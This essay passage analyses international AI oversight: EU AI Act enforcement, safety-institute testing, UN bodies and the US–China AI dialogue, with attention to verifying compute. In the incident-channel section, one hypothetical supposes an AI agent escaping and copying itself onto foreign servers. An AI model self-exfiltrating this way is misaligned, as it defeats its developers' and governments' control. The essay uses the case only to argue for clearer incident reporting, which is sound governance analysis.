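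Talks, information exchanges, testing and inspections involve very different levels of access, though politicians tend to call them all cooperation on AI safety. In talks, officials exchange opinions, and a government can hold talks for years without admitting an inspector. In an information exchange, each side chooses which facts to hand over. Testing lets an outsider run experiments on a model and get results the developer did not choose. An inspector checks hardware or original records at the site, and can ask for things the operator did not offer.

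| Arrangement | What it may see | Whom it may bind | Has its role grown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents on a model, including its training compute, and the model itself | Companies that offer models in the EU | Yes, in tasks and authority, through legislation |
| Network of national AI institutes | Models that developers share or publish | Nobody | More joint testing, no new authority |
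| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Published research and governments' statements | Nobody | Too new to judge |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not settled | Nobody | Still a proposal |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Whatever either government decides to report | Nobody | More subjects, no published procedures |

### What the European Commission can demand

Only the Commission has supranational authority. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must follow the AI Act wherever its headquarters are, and no member state can veto a Commission decision against it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the maximum would be $3 billion, three times what the High Authority for coal and steel could have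 fined the same company for false information. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

An investigation would normally start with documents. Developers of the most capable models have to record how much compute training took and how long it lasted, and the Commission can ask for those records. If the records are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, through the interface customers use or with deeper access, including to the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

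None of these arrangements involves counting chips. The Commission can inspect the premises of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act's articles on models give it no similar power. Officials who doubted a developer's figure for training compute could check it against other documents and the model's abilities, but they could not inspect the machines.

The deadlines are also better suited to keeping records than to preventing a training run. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that a model will reach it. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish such a run in about three days. Honest developers plan their training months ahead and will know in time, but a dishonest one could finish the run and claim to have noticed the total only afterwards.

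The Commission can also oversee only models offered on the European market. A defence ministry that trains a model for its own use has nothing to report under the Act, and a foreign company can avoid the rules by not offering its model in Europe, though few large companies will want to do that. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Commission's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

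The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive comes closer to a declaration of compute. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their size, power and energy use every year, and the figures go into a European database. At roughly a kilowatt per H100, the threshold corresponds to a site with about 500 chips, which would need about two months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is therefore low enough to be useful even for the strictest proposed training limit.

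The database has gaps as a monitoring tool. Operators do not have to list their AI chips, sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, and no European inspector visits to check the figures. But adding a question about chips would be a small amendment to an existing duty, so if the EU ever wants a chip registry, this would be an easier place to start than a new treaty. It would also be a good example of functional spillover, since officials who forecast electricity demand have their own reasons to ask what kind of computing a site does.

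The Commission has already asked for more authority over AI. In November 2025 it proposed that its AI Office should also supervise products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. This proposal is better described as cultivated spillover, in which officials promote a larger role for their own institution, than as a response to problems with enforcement. The Commission made it nine months before it could fine any model developer, so it could not yet have enforced the model rules and found them too weak.

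### Institutes that test by invitation

Britain and the United States set up the first government AI safety institutes after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. A year later, representatives of the EU and nine countries, not including China, met in San Francisco to launch an international network of these institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

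The network tests models, which takes it well beyond a discussion forum. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. An inspectorate would need to solve that problem before it accused anyone of hiding a model's abilities. But the exercise needed no special access, because anyone could download Llama's weights.

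Access to unreleased models depends on agreements between individual institutes and companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Either side can let the cooperation lapse, and governments can interrupt it too, as the American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

Openly released models are an exception because institutes can test them without permission from the developer or its government, even when that government is a rival. In September 2025, for example, the American institute published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Institutes can learn from testing what a model does and how easily users can misuse it, but they cannot tell from the weights which chips trained it or whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model.

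The network has also changed its emphasis. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation" in its institute's name that June. In December 2025 the members renamed the network after "measurement, evaluation and science". The new emphasis makes the network easier for the current American administration to support, and probably less likely to become a regulator.

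The network's influence on binding rules could still grow through the European Commission, which represents the EU in it. If the institutes agree on a good test for dangerous capabilities, the Commission can use it in an evaluation that a developer has no right to refuse. A voluntary method would then have legal consequences in the EU, even though the network had gained no new power. The same could happen with a method for measuring training compute, although the institutes have concentrated on what models can do.

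### A UN panel and a Chinese proposal

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an advisory group appointed by the UN secretary-general considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one at that point. The group thought that states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. Its immediate recommendations included a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025.

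The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on non-military AI in an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. They cannot require a company to answer questions. The Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy. The General Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

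In February 2026, the General Assembly voted by 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. If the United States regards even a research summary as overreach by the UN, it is unlikely to let UN inspectors into American data centres.

The panel could still help prepare for declarations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also summarises research, has a task force that writes methods for estimating national greenhouse gas emissions, and governments later agreed to use those methods in their reports under the climate treaties. An AI panel could similarly recommend a common way to count H100-equivalents or to calculate the FLOP in a training run. Governments would still have to decide to report the numbers, and experts who review a country's climate report do not search for undeclared power stations.

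China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025 with Shanghai as its possible headquarters. Chinese officials say it would share technology, help developing countries and align national rules and standards. They have not offered to open Chinese clusters to it. China's earlier statements on AI governance also emphasise respect for national sovereignty, which is hard to reconcile with inspections a host cannot refuse.

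The organisation could still attract members, because many governments want chips, models and training more than they want inspections. But without the United States, it would have little to monitor except the hardware that American companies had placed in member countries. A technical-aid body could follow the path Mitrany described, providing useful services first and gaining authority much later, but that authority would apply first to the countries with the least compute.

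### The United States and China before Shenzhen

China confirmed in May 2026 that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States. Both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. Officials then discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. These were the first AI talks under the current US administration. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls them the countries' first AI dialogue, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. Nothing lasting came of that meeting, so a new dialogue is weak evidence of a trend towards an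 international monitoring body.

The September summit in Washington produced a more definite result, an agreement on a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) closely matches it, apart from the American preference for the term "super intelligence", so both governments publicly made the same limited commitment. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

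On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China, as a next step, to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Each country's testers would explain how they look for dangerous capabilities, but would not get to examine the other country's unreleased models.

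The incident channel lacks the details that would make it dependable. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Suppose an American company's agent escapes and copies itself onto servers in Shanghai. A prompt warning would help Chinese engineers remove it but also reveal to Beijing which company had lost control and perhaps how. Without an agreed threshold, American officials could convince themselves that the incident was not serious enough to report.

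The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers suggest how this channel might grow and how it might fail. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the centres in 1987, and used them to exchange notices of missile launches. The centres soon carried the notifications required by the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and later those for strategic weapons. An AI channel could likewise carry declarations of chips or training runs one day. But the centres took on this work because leaders signed treaties that required a secure way to exchange data. The centres did not create the demand for inspections and had no authority to judge whether a declaration was true.

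In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call, even though the two defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008.

### What Shenzhen settled

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. China's account included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for better coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

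The next day Trump told reporters that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", though he had long argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. They could be a limit on training, a list of forbidden uses or another statement of principles.

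Bessent reported one substantive agreement between Trump and Xi, that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the two governments' written statements did not include it.

The understanding between Trump and Xi on keeping humans in charge of military AI would go further than the one of November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But both governments put the 2024 understanding in writing, whereas the public knows the new one mainly from a television interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two governments still have to decide what counts as a major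 operation and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Monitoring compute would do almost nothing to help verify this promise. An inspector could count every chip in a military data centre and still not know whether an officer had considered a target for ten minutes or approved it without looking. A joint limit on the size of training runs would make inspections much more necessary. The public accounts of Shenzhen do not mention such a limit, chip declarations or visits to data centres.

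Meanwhile, both governments are still competing. China objected to the American rule on remote access to chips, which came out three days before the leaders met. Trump told reporters on his return that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The same article quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, who thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. This seems a fair reading of what Trump and Bessent have said. That aim leaves room for warnings about accidents, but very little for an inspector who might reveal the size of that lead.

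The Shenzhen meeting therefore added subjects to the dialogue but gave it no new authority. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A published procedure for the incident channel would be modest progress. An agreement to exchange even annual totals of AI chips would matter more for monitoring, because it would be the first commitment between the two countries to declare compute.

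### Who wants an international body?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

These statements do not rule out inspections agreed between the United States and China. Trump announced the guardrails as an arrangement for "the two of us", as KJZZ reports, within days of rejecting global regulation. The United States is therefore much more hostile to an IAEA for AI than to a small joint agency like the one Argentina and Brazil created. Trump's position has also changed quickly. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set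 up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, but two months later he was promising safeguards.

China is friendlier to international organisations but no more forthcoming about its own compute. It supports a central role for the UN, has proposed an organisation of its own and regularly calls for human control of AI. It could hold all of these positions and still keep foreign inspectors out. A better test of its intentions would be its response to a specific offer, such as reciprocal visits to one data centre in each country.

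Other governments are more open to a new institution. Twenty states and the EU raised the idea of a global oversight body in a joint call. This shows some demand, and the EU at least knows from its own experience what binding supervision involves. But the call does not commit the signatories to funding or admitting inspectors, and they cannot consent on behalf of the two countries that matter most.

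In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. The Council could order a state to accept inspections, as it did with Iraq in 1991, but the United States or China could veto the order. It might conceivably impose inspections on a smaller country, which would repeat the inequality that critics of the nuclear regime complain about.

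Eleven days earlier, Amodei had set out his own programme in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a developer could learn things that no government institute can now see. However, they would depend on the company's permission, and Chinese officials would learn nothing from the presence of evaluators in San Francisco unless they had a reason to believe them.

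These positions leave a gap between what companies say is necessary and what the main governments will accept. Companies can partly close this gap by admitting auditors, but they cannot assure other states that their own government has no secret computing cluster.

### Middle powers as verifiers

Countries without a frontier AI industry could do some of the verification work that the United States and China do not trust each other to do. Under proposals for middle-power verification, these countries would develop the equipment, train inspectors and perhaps carry out the inspections. The proposals appeal mainly because the work could start before the two superpowers agree on anything.

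The test-ban network began in a similar way. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, governments negotiating on disarmament in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could share data on suspected nuclear tests. The group ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, using stations in many countries. When negotiators wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they had a tested design to include. Britain and Norway later practised inspecting warheads together, with Norway taking part as a country without nuclear weapons.

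Research on compute monitoring could divide the work in the same way, but it cannot take twenty years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a run of 10²² FLOP, the lowest threshold in the published proposals, in about seven hours. One team could try to hide such a run while another looked for it with power meters, network taps and logs, which would be far more informative than another design on paper.

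Public funding is important because companies have little reason to pay for devices that inspectors would use against them. Several middle powers could together pay for hardware that rival states could trust, if the cost matches the UN Scientific Advisory Board's most optimistic estimate. A funded programme might also show that such hardware cannot be built, and it would help governments to know that before they sign a treaty that depends on it.

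Some middle powers have useful records as well as money. Two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips are South Korean, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only manufacturer of the most advanced chip-printing machines. South Korea and the Netherlands could use records of memory sales and machine deliveries to check a chip registry without entering an American or Chinese data centre.

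Neutrality is harder to arrange. South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies, and China would have reason to doubt their discretion. The 1953 Korean armistice dealt with a similar problem by letting each side choose two neutral countries. The United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the other side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. Their teams were supposed to check ports to make sure neither side brought in reinforcements. The members split along political lines over alleged violations, inspectors in the North were obstructed, and in 1956 the UN Command ended the inspections in the South.

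A compute agreement could improve on the Korean arrangement by requiring both sides to approve every verifying country, or by adding a member that neither side chose alone. It could also limit verifiers to checks that are harder to dispute, such as whether a serial number is present. The verifiers would still need access, which the teams in Korea lost when governments no longer wanted them there.

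Middle powers may also have fewer American-owned clusters on which to test verification equipment. Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and would penalise those that tried, according to KJZZ. If he carries this out, more of the world's compute will be on American territory, where only the US government can admit foreign inspectors. A country that wanted to run tests would have to use its existing sites or buy its own chips, in many cases with an American licence.
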